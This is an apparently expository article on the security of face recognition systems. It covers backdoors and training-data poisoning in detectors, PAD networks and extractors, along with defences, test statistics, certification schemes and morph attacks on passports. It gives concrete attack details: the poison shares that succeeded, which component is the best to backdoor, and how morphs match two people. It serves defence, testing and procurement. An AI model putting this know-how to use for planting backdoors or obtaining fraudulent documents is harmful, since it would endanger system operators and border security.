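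Some of the failed Master Face models of Le Roux and colleagues still matched two people in up to 100% of cases when both wore the trigger, so an attacker with an insider could have used these models for an All-to-One attack.

### From one network to the whole system

A backdoor in one network is useful only if the rest of the system lets the attacker through. Le Roux and colleagues therefore tested 15 attacks in their 20 pipelines, in a paper that the IEEE conference SaTML accepted for 2026. They compromised only one network at a time and added the triggers digitally to pictures of 256 people. For each attack they calculated a survival rate:

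survival rate = D × P × M

D is the detector's average precision on faces with the trigger, roughly the share of those faces that it finds correctly. P is the share of faces with the trigger that the PAD network accepts as live. M is the share of pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that the matcher accepts as the same person.

The highest rates came from an attack on the detector. Its backdoor rotates the predicted positions of the eyes, nose and mouth by 30 degrees when the detector receives the trigger, here a faint pattern over the whole face. The alignment step then turns the face to the wrong angle. In one pipeline, the result was

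0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 93.4%

The PAD network and the extractor were both clean. The PAD network accepted 97.6% of these crooked faces, and the extractor gave them embeddings so similar that 98.3% of the pairs matched. With a different PAD network and everything else unchanged, only 1.6% of the faces passed, and the survival rate fell to 0.9%. A more transparent version of the pattern reached only 7.8% in the original pipeline.

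In the same pipeline, a backdoor in the extractor with a patch as its trigger gave

0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 19.8%

This backdoor worked almost perfectly on every face that reached the extractor, but the PAD network had already rejected about four fifths of them. It was not detecting the backdoor. The pictures showed live people, and the PAD network probably mistook the pasted patch for a sign of a fake. (For clean faces, the published table gives 96.0% in this column under a heading for false rejections. This is almost certainly the share accepted, which is how an earlier version of the paper labels the column.)

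The averages over all 20 pipelines show how much depends on the trigger.

| What the attacker changes | Patch | Pattern over the whole face |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, so that it reports the trigger as a face | 19.4% | 74.8% |
| Detector, so that it misplaces the eyes, nose and mouth | 8.9% | 36.5% |
| PAD network | 2.4% (36.5% with trigger glasses) | 61.0% |
| Extractor, using changed labels | 19.7% | 64.1% |

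Buyers who examine only the extractor may therefore miss the more dangerous component, the detector. Backdooring it with a whole-face pattern was the attacker's best option in 16 of the 20 pipelines. Such patterns are hardly practical in front of a camera, but an attacker who can inject images after the camera would not have that problem.

The rates are probably too high for a well-configured system, because the test used a matcher so lenient that about 5% of pairs of different people matched even without a trigger. The formula also covers only the attacker's own attempt, but in an All-to-One attack the insider must get past the PAD network at enrolment too.

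Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 19.8% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.802³, or 48%. In practice the same face and trigger may fail for the same reason each time, but a limit on attempts is still worthwhile.

The formula also understates the danger of a backdoor in the PAD network, because it counts only matches between different people. An attacker could hold up a photograph of an enrolled person together with the trigger. This attack could succeed without any mistake by the extractor, since the photograph shows the enrolled person. With trigger glasses in the pipeline above, the detector found 97.0% of the faces and the PAD network accepted 86.6% of the fakes, so about 84% would have reached the extractor. Some would then fail to match because the glasses cover part of the face.

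Additional filters do not necessarily help. Some passport systems check the quality of a face image before using it, but in a preliminary test such a check accepted about 90% of the faces with a patch.

### How much poison is enough

Le Roux and colleagues also tested progressively smaller shares of poisoned pictures on MobileFaceNet, using a patch and changed labels. When 0.05% of the training data was poisoned, the attack still succeeded in at least 99.5% of cases in every test set. At 0.01% it failed, with success rates between 0.4% and 4.2%.

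They attribute the sudden drop to the long gaps between poisoned pictures during training. The network processes pictures in batches of 1,024, so a share of 0.05% puts an average of 0.5 poisoned pictures in each batch, while 0.01% puts only 0.1 in each. In the longer gaps, the network seems to lose what it has learned about the trigger. The limit may therefore differ with other training settings. With batches of 4,096, for example, a share of 0.01% would put about 0.4 poisoned pictures in each batch, close to the 0.5 above. Results from one extractor and one trigger are not enough to treat 0.01% as a safe level.

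The result still helps to judge the VGG Face figures. An attacker could buy 0.17% of that dataset for 1,000 dollars, which is more than three times the share that worked here. The assumed forensic detector would have left 0.017%, which is between the share that worked and the share that failed. But the experiment put all the poison under one name, while someone who buys cheap domains gets pictures scattered over many names.

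### A trigger made of paper

Because a patch pasted into an image file differs from an object in front of a camera, Le Roux and colleagues trained another MobileFaceNet with a beige sticky note as the trigger, using 20 photographs of the note held at different angles. They installed the model behind the same types of detector and PAD network as in the calculations above and photographed ten people holding the note, nine times over two days.

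About 70% of pairs of different people matched when both pictures were taken on the same day, but only about 20% matched when they were taken on different days. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to most attacks, because the insider usually enrols some time before the attacker arrives. Both figures are rough, because with about 50 pairs the statistical margin is more than ten percentage points either way. The true margin is wider, because the pairs come from the same ten people.

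The sticky-note result also casts doubt on the protection from PAD in the digital test. Only 19.8% of attacks survived the PAD network in that test, but 70% survived with a real piece of paper on the same day. A real object has no pasted edges for the PAD network to detect. But the note was easy to spoil, and failed when a hand covered two of its sides, when someone drew a large circle on it, or when squeezing it made the light fall unevenly.

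The detector backdoor that reports a trigger as a face worked even better with a printed trigger. When the insider and the attacker used the same printed pattern, more than 95% of attacks survived. With the backdoor that misplaces the eyes, the predicted positions flickered between right and wrong. The researchers did not calculate a rate for this test, so the 93.4% for this backdoor applies only to image files.

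### Controls for whoever trains the model

Le Roux and colleagues recommend large datasets with many people and a maximum number of pictures per person. The maximum limits how much poison an attacker can put under one name. In a dataset of five million pictures with no more than 100 per person, one name can account for at most 0.002% of the data, a fifth of the share at which the attack failed in their experiment. VGG Face has so few people that each accounts for about 0.04% of the pictures on average, which is between the shares at which the attack failed and worked. To follow the recommendation, the developer has to find more people and discard some good pictures. The recommendation also assumes that the attacker uses only one name. Le Roux and colleagues derived it from the same experiment and did not test it against an attacker who uses several.

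Their second defence, Early Identity Pruning, relies on extractors usually learning a trigger faster than they learn a face. During the first part of training, the developer records how well the network recognises each person, and every 500 batches removes the best-recognised person from the training data, until ten are gone. (The published pseudocode selects the person with the lowest accuracy, which contradicts the text and is presumably a misprint.) In tests with five extractors, the attack no longer worked after batch 3,000, by which time the method had removed six people. The full procedure removes nine innocent people out of thousands, and the finished models were about as accurate as normally trained ones.

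Early Identity Pruning has worked only when a model is trained from scratch. Developers often adapt an existing model instead, and Le Roux and colleagues planted their own extractor backdoors by adapting a clean network. Early Identity Pruning also depends on the trigger being easy to learn and the poisoned images carrying few names. An adaptive attacker would try to change one of these conditions, but the published test did not include such an attacker.

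For detectors, an earlier version of the paper recommends running several other detectors over the training pictures and removing any picture where their results disagree with the labels. This should expose pictures with a face marked where there is none, or with rotated eye positions. The check takes some computing time and assumes that the other detectors do not share the backdoor. The earlier version gives no measured detection rate for it, against either ordinary or adaptive attackers.

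### Comparing two extractors

An operator who didn't train the model can run a second extractor beside it. Two extractors give different embeddings for the same picture, so Unnervik and colleagues first train a small translator, a single linear layer:

t = We + c

Here e is the embedding from one extractor, and the translator's parameters W and c are learned so that t is as close as possible to the other extractor's embedding of the same picture. About 70,000 face pictures without names are available for this, and the operator needs neither the original training data nor access to the models' internals. In operation, the system calculates the cosine similarity between t and the other extractor's embedding. If a trigger makes one extractor's embedding match the victim while the other's still matches the attacker, the similarity is low and the system can reject the picture.

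The operator has to decide how many ordinary pictures the comparison may flag by mistake. The table gives the share of trigger pictures the comparison missed at three settings, averaged over the ten combinations of models and triggers the researchers tested.

| Ordinary pictures flagged | Trigger pictures missed, average | Trigger pictures missed, worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 91.3% |
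| 1% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 12.8% |

A site with 10,000 entries a day would have about 100 false alarms at the 1% setting and 500 at the 5% setting. It would also have to run two extractors on every picture.

Le Roux and colleagues write that at least one of the two models must be known to be clean, and call this a demanding requirement. But Unnervik and colleagues hold that both models may have backdoors, as long as the backdoors differ, and they tested such pairs. This weaker condition follows from how the method works but is not easy to check. Two suppliers who trained on the same poisoned web dataset could sell models with the same backdoor, and the models' results would agree.

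The detection results favour pairs of similar extractors over pairs of very different ones. At the 1% setting, pairs of the same design with one clean model missed between 0.6% and 13.2% of trigger pictures, while pairs of different designs missed between 32.4% and 49.3%. The best choice may be two models of the same design from suppliers with separate training data, if the operator can find them.

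Le Roux and colleagues tested the method against One-to-One attacks with digital triggers. They suppose that it would also work against All-to-One attacks but did not test this. Their main experiments did not include an attacker who tries to keep the two models in agreement.

### Defences borrowed from classification

Researchers have developed many defences for ordinary image classifiers. One of them, spectral signature analysis, looks for training pictures whose features inside the network are outliers, because those pictures could be poisoned. Other methods prune suspicious neurons or retrain the network to unlearn the trigger. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) notes that spectral signature analysis has difficulty with subtle backdoors. It also describes pruning, retraining and unlearning as reactive methods that require a lot of computation, especially for large face recognition systems.

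These defences often assume a fixed list of outputs. Le Roux and colleagues recommend them for PAD networks, which meet this assumption because their only outputs are "live" and "fake". Fewer defences are available for extractors. In a doctoral thesis on backdoors in face recognition, Unnervik (2024) writes that backdoor detection is an active field of research, but that researchers have paid little or no attention to open-set systems.

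Attackers have already adapted to these defences. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) use make-up as the trigger and vary it from picture to picture, so the poisoned pictures no longer form the compact group in the network's features that several defences look for. The attacker only needs to query the target model, not see its weights. The researchers report that the attack gets past existing defences, so a supplier's statement that a model has passed a spectral check is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

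### Signed weights and records of origin

A supplier can compute a hash of the weights file and sign the hash, and the operator can check the signature before every installation. This takes little effort and reveals any change made to the file after signing, including direct changes to the weights. It works only if the supplier keeps the signing key safe and the operator obtained the matching public key through a trustworthy channel.

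As with a dataset, however, a supplier can validly sign a model that already contains a backdoor. The supplier should therefore provide a signed record of how the model was made. The record should identify the exact copy of the dataset, with hashes, and any existing model used as a starting point. It should also list the training settings, the data checks and their results, and everyone who could change the data or code.

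Such a record makes lying riskier and helps after an incident, for instance by showing which other models used the same poisoned dataset. But the operator usually can't verify it. Retraining the model from the record would be expensive, and small numerical differences between computers might lead to different weights. The starting model also needs a record, because a backdoor can remain when a developer adapts a model with further training, as Unnervik and colleagues point out.

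### What the weights alone reveal

A buyer who has only the finished weights can check that the file is the one the supplier signed and measure the model's accuracy on their own pictures. Good accuracy is no evidence against a backdoor. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the clean MobileFaceNet of Le Roux and colleagues reached 99.6%, and the version with the patch backdoor reached 99.5%. A stricter measure is the share of genuine pairs rejected when the system accepts one in 10,000 strangers. With the backdoor, this share rose from 15.3% to 20.1% in MobileFaceNet but fell from 30.7% to 26.3% in another extractor, GhostFaceNetV2.

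The buyer can also test the model inside the complete system, which sometimes reveals a fault that testing the model alone misses. One poisoned GhostFaceNetV2 performed normally by itself, but in the complete system it matched almost any two faces, with or without a trigger. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the alignment step added grey borders to the pictures, which acted as the trigger.

The buyer can also test for triggers by photographing different people with the same sticky note, glasses or mask and checking whether the model matches them with one another more often than without it. This finds only the triggers that the buyer thinks of. A patch over a tenth of the aligned face covers about 1,250 pixels, which allows far too many patterns to try them all.

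A computer can instead search for a pattern that makes different people match, but finding one would not prove that someone planted a backdoor, because clean extractors have such patterns too. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) showed that an insider can exploit these patterns by enrolling with one. In the tests by Le Roux and colleagues, this attack on clean extractors had an average survival rate of 24.3%, compared with 19.7% for the planted patch. A failed search would not prove that the model is clean either, because it might have missed the trigger.

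The buyer also cannot tell from the weights which pictures were used in training or whether anyone limited the number per person. The buyer depends on the supplier's records for this and has to request them for the detector and the PAD network as well as the extractor.

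## Testing the system before it is put into use

The weights of a model reveal little about how it will behave, so the operator should test the assembled system before enrolling anyone. The tests should come in this order:

1. Measure the recognition errors (FMR and FNMR) at the threshold the system will use, with the real cameras and lighting. For a system that searches a database, use a database of the planned size.
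2. Calculate the same errors for each demographic group, without moving the threshold.
3. Attack each component separately. Testers check whether the detector still places the eyes correctly when people wear unusual objects, and which fakes the PAD network accepts. They then switch PAD off and check which fakes match the victim.
4. Attack the complete system in its final configuration, including the number of attempts it allows.

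The threshold has to stay the same throughout the test. Otherwise a supplier could report false matches at a strict setting and false non-matches at a loose one, making both error rates look low.

Component tests help locate faults, but they don't show how often an attack gets through the whole system. Suppose the PAD network accepts 10% of masks of a certain type, and 80% of these masks match the victim. If the two results are independent, 8% of the masks pass both checks. If the masks that fool the PAD network are also the most lifelike, up to 10% could pass. Some faults appear only in the complete system, such as the extractor matching almost everyone once the alignment step added grey borders.

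### Why clean images can't reveal a backdoor

The first two steps can't show whether a network has a backdoor, because a backdoored network can give the same output as a clean one on every image without the trigger. A larger test set doesn't help if the added images also lack the trigger.

Even if a trigger appeared in the test by chance, the tester would probably not notice it. Suppose the trigger is a certain model of glasses, and two of 1,000 test subjects happen to wear it. The test compares 499,500 pairs, and the backdoor affects only the pair wearing the glasses. The tester would see one extra false match and take it for an ordinary error.

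### How many attempts a claim needs

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. A single success raises it to about 1.6%. If none of 30 attempts succeeds, the bound is about 10%, so a supplier who reports 30 failed attacks has not ruled out that one attack in ten works. To claim that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

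The bound also depends on the confidence level. The *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies biometric products, use an 80% confidence level for recognition errors. The 3 in the formula then becomes 1.61, and 300 comparisons without an error give a bound of 0.54% instead of 1%. A system whose true error rate equals this 0.54% bound has a one in five chance of completing the 300 comparisons without an error.

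Recognition tests need fewer people than these numbers suggest, because testers can compare everyone with everyone else. A group of n people gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 25 people give 300 pairs and 245 people give 29,890. If none of the 29,890 pairs produces a false match, the 95% upper bound on the false match rate is about one in 10,000. A bound of one in a million would take about 2,450 people.

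But these pairs are not independent. One person who resembles many others can cause dozens of false matches, and a test without that person misses them all. The FIDO Alliance therefore requires bootstrapping, a method from ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for testing biometric recognition. The laboratory draws people at random from its test group, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then draws each person's references and attempts the same way and calculates the error rate. It repeats this at least 1,000 times, and 80% of the results must be below the limit. In a simulation with 298,900 comparisons, a system could make at most 23 errors if it was to demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000. The simulation distributed the errors at random, and a system whose errors cluster on a few people would be allowed fewer.

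Bootstrapping fails when the test finds no errors, because every redrawn sample also has none. In that case, FIDO laboratories use the simple formula, which treats the pairs as independent and therefore gives a somewhat too optimistic bound.

Small groups are a problem in the second step. A group of 50 people gives only 1,225 pairs, so even if the test finds no false matches, the 95% upper bound on the false match rate is 0.24%. To show a rate of at most one in 10,000 within each group, the tester needs about 245 people from each.

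### Repeated attempts and the worst attack type

The number of attempts in an attack test can be misleading. If a tester holds one mask of one volunteer up to the camera 300 times, the result depends mostly on that mask and that face. A badly painted mask may fail all 300 times, while another mask succeeds almost every time.

FIDO laboratories make one attack object of each type for each of 15 people and present it ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type. If no attempt succeeds and all attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 2%. If each object either always works or never does, the test contains only 15 independent results, and the bound is 18%. The true bound is somewhere in between, so a tester with a limited budget should use more people and more attack objects instead of repeating the same attempt.

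ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), is the international standard for PAD tests. It gives an example of how an average detection rate can mislead. One system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% on average. Another detects 85% of each type. The first has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who learns about the tenth type will use only that type. The standard therefore defines a separate rate for the most successful attack type among those that need a given level of skill and resources.

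An average error rate over strangers is meaningful because they don't choose their faces to suit the matcher. This reasoning doesn't extend to attacks, because attackers choose their method. No list of attack methods is complete, and ISO/IEC warns that error rates measured with one set of attack objects do not carry over to another set and may not carry over to another laboratory.

### What the standards and certificates cover

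The ISO/IEC 19795 series covers recognition errors. Part 1 (2021) sets out the principles and statistics, and *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024) deals with differences between demographic groups. Part 10 is the best basis for the second step, although ISO/IEC has already marked it for revision. Laboratories can get accredited for such tests. BixeLab was the first to do so, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO face verification program, certifies Aware*.

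ISO/IEC 30107-3, now in its second edition, covers presentation attacks, which take place at the camera. It excludes all other attacks and the security of the system as a whole. It describes how to test and report, but certification schemes set the pass marks. Suppliers who advertise a product as "compliant with ISO 30107-3" are speaking loosely, because the standard's conformance rules apply to the evaluation rather than the product. A laboratory can follow those rules fully and still find that the product fails.

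Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Evaluators estimate how much knowledge, skill and equipment a successful attack takes, so there is no single pass mark for all products. The Biometric iTC, a group of experts, writes the test activities for biometrics. A product that completes them all normally passes, and an evaluator who still wants to fail it must give specific reasons. A buyer should therefore check which activities the evaluation included.

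FIDO certification has fixed pass marks. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the requirements, from January 2025, as the active one. FIDO has one programme for the biometric part of authenticators, such as the face unlock of a phone, and another for remote identity checks, in which a selfie is compared with the photo on a document. The table shows the limits. FAR and FRR in the table are the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection after all the attempts the product allows in one transaction. The last column gives the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks that get past both PAD and the matcher.

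| Programme and level | People in the recognition test | FAR | FRR | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticator, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% for each type |
| Authenticator, level 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% for each type |
| Authenticator, level 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% for each type |
| Authenticator, level 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% for each type |
| Remote check, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% for each type, 4% overall |
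| Remote check, level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7% with a photographed document, 5% with an electronically read photo | 7% for each type, 4% overall |

(One passage of the requirements assigns the FAR limits for authenticators differently, but only the limits in the table fit the numbers of people tested.)

At the levels tested with 25 people, the supplier must also use its own data to support a claimed FAR of one in 10,000 or better. The laboratory checks the supplier's report and whether the laboratory's own results are consistent with it, but the laboratory's test is too small to confirm the claim. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test of 300 independent pairs would still have a 74% chance of finding no false match.

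The attack limits are less strict than they look. FIDO laboratories apply a confidence bound to recognition errors but compare the measured IAPAR directly with the limit, so a product that accepts ten of 150 attacks of one type passes a 7% limit. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 11%. Remote checks may allow a user five transactions, which would give an attacker with a success rate of ten in 150 about a 29% chance of getting through at least once, assuming independent results.

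The limit for each attack type is still essential. In a remote check, a laboratory tests 14 types with 150 attempts each, or 2,100 in total, and the overall limit allows 84 successes. Without the limit for each type, all 84 could belong to one type, which would then succeed 56% of the time.

A published certificate doesn't show the rate for each type of attack. The one that FIDO Alliance lists for Aware's remote identity check gives an IAPAR of 1.05%. This matches 22 successes in 2,100 attempts, so it is probably an average over all types. The laboratory has to record the rate for each type in its report, but only the supplier may share that report. Certificates also apply to a particular software version and expire. For example, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists version 9.0.3 of iProov Dynamic Liveness as certified until January 2028.

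The optional FIDO test of demographic groups covers only false rejections, which must stay below 6% in each age, gender and skin-tone group. This protects users from being rejected more often than others, but the test does not check whether strangers from the same group match each other too easily, which is the greater security risk. The FIDO Alliance also advises laboratories to leave identical twins out of the recognition test, so that test does not show how well a product distinguishes lookalikes.

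*Personal identification* (2026), a newer specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), goes further. Its Part 5, CEN/TS 18212-5, covers face recognition and took effect on 1 July 2026. The final draft, from January 2026, covers interoperability, recognition performance and attacks. It includes tests with lookalikes, morphs, videos, masks and make-up, as well as attacks on the reference store and injection attacks. The applicable tests and pass marks depend on the intended use. For example, the draft lists tests with morphs and lookalikes for enrolment in a digital identity wallet, but not for remote checks by video conference in which a human makes the final decision. A buyer should therefore check which application profile the laboratory used.

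### Stages without an agreed test

None of these standards and schemes has an established test for poisoned training data or backdoored models, so the first two stages of the lifecycle, data collection and training, have no agreed pass mark. The scope of ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes both, FIDO laboratories receive a finished product, and the final draft of the CEN specification lists no such test.

Such a test is hard to design because only the attacker knows the trigger of a backdoor, whereas a PAD laboratory can start from known types of attack object. Testing one object on 25 volunteers gives 300 pairs, and even if none match, the result is evidence only about that object.

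Tests cover the later stages unevenly, and those for attacks in front of the camera are the most mature. For injection attacks, FIDO laboratories check only the supplier's documentation, while the CEN specification includes a practical test. Updates are a problem for every scheme because, according to ISO/IEC, even a slight change to hardware or software can make earlier PAD measurements useless.

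### Testing with an adaptive attacker

In a fixed test, the laboratory prepares a set of images or objects and presents them to every product in the same way. This makes products comparable, and the operator can repeat the test after an update. But a supplier who knows the set can train the PAD network on it, and a good result may then mean only that the network has learned the set.

An adaptive tester studies the defence and looks for a way around it. Suppose an operator runs two extractors and rejects images on which they disagree. A fixed test would replay known triggers that affect one extractor, whereas an adaptive tester would look for a trigger that affects both in the same way, so that they still agree.

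Before the test, the operator and the testers agree on what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, time and money. The testers may see only whether the system accepts them, or they may also see its scores or even its weights. They try an attack, study the response, change the attack and try again. If they have the weights, they should optimise the attack against the matcher, the PAD network and any extra defence at once, because an attack that ignores a defence makes that defence look stronger than it is.

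When the testers have found their best attack, they should stop changing it and measure its success rate on new people with newly made objects, because the results from the search are unreliable. Suppose they try 20 versions of a mask ten times each, and every version has a true success rate of 5%. There is an over 80% chance that at least one version will succeed two or more times, and so appear to work at least 20% of the time.

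If the search finds nothing, the formula for the upper bound doesn't apply, because the attempts were all different and a better tester might have succeeded. The report should instead state who the testers were, what access they had, what they tried and how long they spent.

FIDO tests are partly adaptive. Four of the eight more demanding attack types have to be tailored to the product, but the laboratory gives the supplier the recipes well in advance, and all the attacks take little expertise. ISO/IEC 30107-3 also has a clause on iterative testing to find effective attack objects.

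Adaptive tests are expensive, and not every site needs a long one. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) stresses that most weaknesses reported by academics are still at the laboratory testing stage. For an office door with a guard beside it, a fixed test and a few days of adaptive testing may be enough. A bank that opens accounts remotely should spend more on testing, because attackers can practise at home and try again under another name.

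### Evidence to ask a supplier for

A buyer should ask for the following before signing a contract:

- the full laboratory report as well as the certificate, with the scheme, its version, the level or application profile, and the expiry date
- the exact versions of the detector, PAD network, extractor and matcher that the laboratory tested, with all thresholds, and confirmation that the delivered system is the same
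- the FMR and FNMR at the delivered threshold, with the number of people, comparisons and errors, and the confidence level of any bound
- both rates for each demographic group, including false matches between members of the same group, and results for lookalikes
- the success rate of every attack type, with the number of people, objects and attempts, and proof that the objects matched their victims when PAD was off
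- results of attacks on the complete system, including injection attacks, with the number of attempts allowed
- a report on adaptive testing that states the testers' time, access and methods, including attacks that failed
- signed records of the training data and training of all three networks, and the results of any search for poisoned images or backdoors
- a list of the changes after which the supplier will repeat the tests, and of the attacks that nobody has tested

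## Enrolling people

The matcher compares each new image with a stored reference, but it cannot check whether that reference shows the person named in the record. If an operator stores an impostor's face under Alice's name, even a clean and accurate model will accept the impostor as Alice at every visit and reject Alice herself. Tests before deployment do not reveal the problem, because testers know whose face is in each reference they use.

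An attacker can create a false reference by enrolling under another person's name, submitting a morph, or enrolling with a pattern on the face that other people can wear later. None of these requires access to the model or its training data.

### Why a morph matches two people

Software can make a morph by adjusting two portraits to a common face shape and blending them, or a generative model can produce a face between the two. Such tools are widely available and take little expertise, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide for passport offices and border agencies.

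An extractor maps similar images to nearby embeddings, so a blend of two faces usually lands between them. Let a and b be the embeddings of the two portraits, both of length 1, and s their cosine similarity. An ideal morph m would lie exactly halfway between them, and its similarity to each would be

cos(m, a) = cos(m, b) = √((1 + s) / 2)

For two strangers, s is close to 0 and the result is 0.71, far above a threshold of 0.28. A traveller's live image at a border differs from their portrait. If the similarity between the two is 0.6, the live image's similarity to the ideal morph is about 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.42, which is still a match. This assumes that the differences do not make the live image more or less similar to the other person.

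Real morphs are less exact, but many still match both people. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, made 40,799 morphs from immigration portraits. They paired people of the same sex and birthplace whose ages differed by no more than a year. They then compared each morph with other photos of both people, at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000. In 52.4% of cases, the morph matched both people in every matcher they tried.

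People who look alike make better morphs. Raising s from 0 to 0.2 raises the ideal similarity from 0.71 to 0.77, which helps modestly against a machine. Resemblance helps more against human officials. Ngan and Grother expect an alert official to notice a blend of a man and a woman, but not so easily a blend of two people of the same sex and race and of similar age. Blends of siblings or twins are even harder to notice. The two faces also don't have to contribute equally. According to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*, Uwe Seidel of the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, said that 30% of another person's features can be enough for a match. The applicant at the counter can therefore look very much like the photo they hand in.

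Face recognition has become more accurate but is still vulnerable to morphs. NIST measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both contributors at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that Ngan presented results for five leading developers at a workshop in May 2026. Their matchers rejected far fewer genuine users than seven years earlier, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. At the same workshop, Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna presented early research that was somewhat more hopeful about the resistance of newer systems, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

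The geometry suggests why more accurate extractors don't resist morphs better. A good extractor has to recognise people despite ageing, poor lighting and a poor camera. If better training raises the similarity between a live image and the person's own portrait from 0.6 to 0.8, the similarity to the ideal morph also rises, from 0.42 to 0.57. A threshold of 0.6 would then accept the portrait and reject the morph, but it would also reject people whose photo is old or bad. NIST hopes the weakness will disappear if developers build extractors that can tell twins apart, since these should also be able to tell a morph from its contributors.

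### Morphs in real passports

A passport office that accepts a morph prints it on a genuine document and stores it in the chip with a valid signature. Ngan and Grother call the result a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. It passes forgery checks, and both people whose faces were combined in the morph can travel on it.

The best-documented cases come from Slovenia. Matjaž Torkar of the Slovenian interior ministry described them at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). In 2020, the authorities caught several passengers on one flight whose passports had morphed photos. They had already passed through automatic gates when a Polish border guard noticed one of them. The travellers wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros. According to Science Norway's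 *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, Albanians could buy a package that included an itinerary to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw and a Slovenian passport with a photo that blended their face with its Slovenian owner's.

Another case was a protest. In September 2018, Der Spiegel reported that the activist group Peng! Kollektiv had smuggled a photomontage into a passport.

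In Australia, the immigration authorities found suspected morphs in visa applications submitted through a phone app. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince describes several pictures in which different travellers' features appear in the middle of the same man's head, above the same yellow shirt. He can't confirm that the pictures are morphs because the originals are missing. He suspects that travel agents were responsible for most of the rule-breaking in the app.

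European border inspectors have found over 1,000 passports with morphs, according to Science Norway. In a survey at a NIST conference, ten of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 incidents in 2024, and another six had seen at least 50. The respondents may have counted some of the same cases, and nobody knows how many morphs went unnoticed. Ngan and Grother note that ordinary border and immigration work, rather than morph detectors, uncovered the known cases.

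### Detection with and without a second photo

Single-image morph attack detection (S-MAD) examines only the suspicious photo. It looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or irregular edges around the iris and nostrils. It can also use camera noise, because every camera leaves its own faint pattern and a morph of photos from two cameras contains a mixture of both.

Differential morph attack detection (D-MAD) compares the suspicious photo with one known to be genuine, such as a live image from a border gate. Most D-MAD programs build on face recognition networks and compare the identities in the two photos. Age and lighting also make two photos of one person differ, but with a morph, part of the difference comes from another person's face. Some programs try to reconstruct that face, and NIST has added a test for such programs.

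S-MAD programs learn to recognise the traces left by particular morphing tools. NIST reported in August 2025 that they can detect up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos, but only if their training included examples from the same morphing software. With unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall to well below 40%. The best D-MAD programs detected between 72% and 90%, depending on how the morphs were made. Detection has still improved greatly since July 2020, when *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that S-MAD programs generally missed over 88% of morphs at the same 1% false alarm rate.

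The problem persists because new morphing methods keep appearing. NIST recently added two based on diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, and Ngan said in May 2026 that S-MAD still has trouble with unfamiliar types of morph. To address this, researchers in Ljubljana trained a detector on simulated traces of morphing instead of finished morphs, and they report better results on high-quality morphs.

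Printing and scanning photos also makes S-MAD less reliable. In the 2020 tests, most programs flagged nearly all printed and scanned photos as morphs, including genuine ones. One program detected a set of digital morphs well, but its miss rate rose by 49% after the testers printed and scanned them. An office that accepts paper photos should therefore ask for test results on printed and scanned images.

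D-MAD is more reliable, but a passport office often has no second photo to compare. For a first application by post, only S-MAD is possible. At a renewal, the office can use the applicant's earlier photos, but if the applicant supplied those too, they may contain the same morph. An office that photographs applicants live hardly needs D-MAD, because it can print that photo in the passport. D-MAD is therefore most useful at borders, for detecting morphs in passports already in circulation.

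Passport offices with a searchable database can also detect morphs by searching it for each submitted photo. Ngan and colleagues searched for each photo among 1.6 million people with eight 1:N programs and trained a small neural network on the two highest similarity scores. A genuine renewal photo usually gives a very high score against the applicant's earlier photos, while a morph gives a high but noticeably lower one. With several earlier photos per person, the best version detected 98% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 83% at 0.1%. With only one photo per person, it detected 74% at the 0.1% false alarm rate if both contributors were in the database, and 65% if only the applicant was. For new applicants it detected 0.2%, because the database held no earlier photos of them for comparison.

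These results may be too good for everyday use. All the morphs came from one tool, and all the portraits were of high quality.

### What an alarm is worth

Morphs are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an office receives one million applications a year, including 100 morphs. A detector that misses 20% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos finds 80 morphs and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to investigate 126 photos for each morph they find. The table repeats the calculation with NIST's figures.

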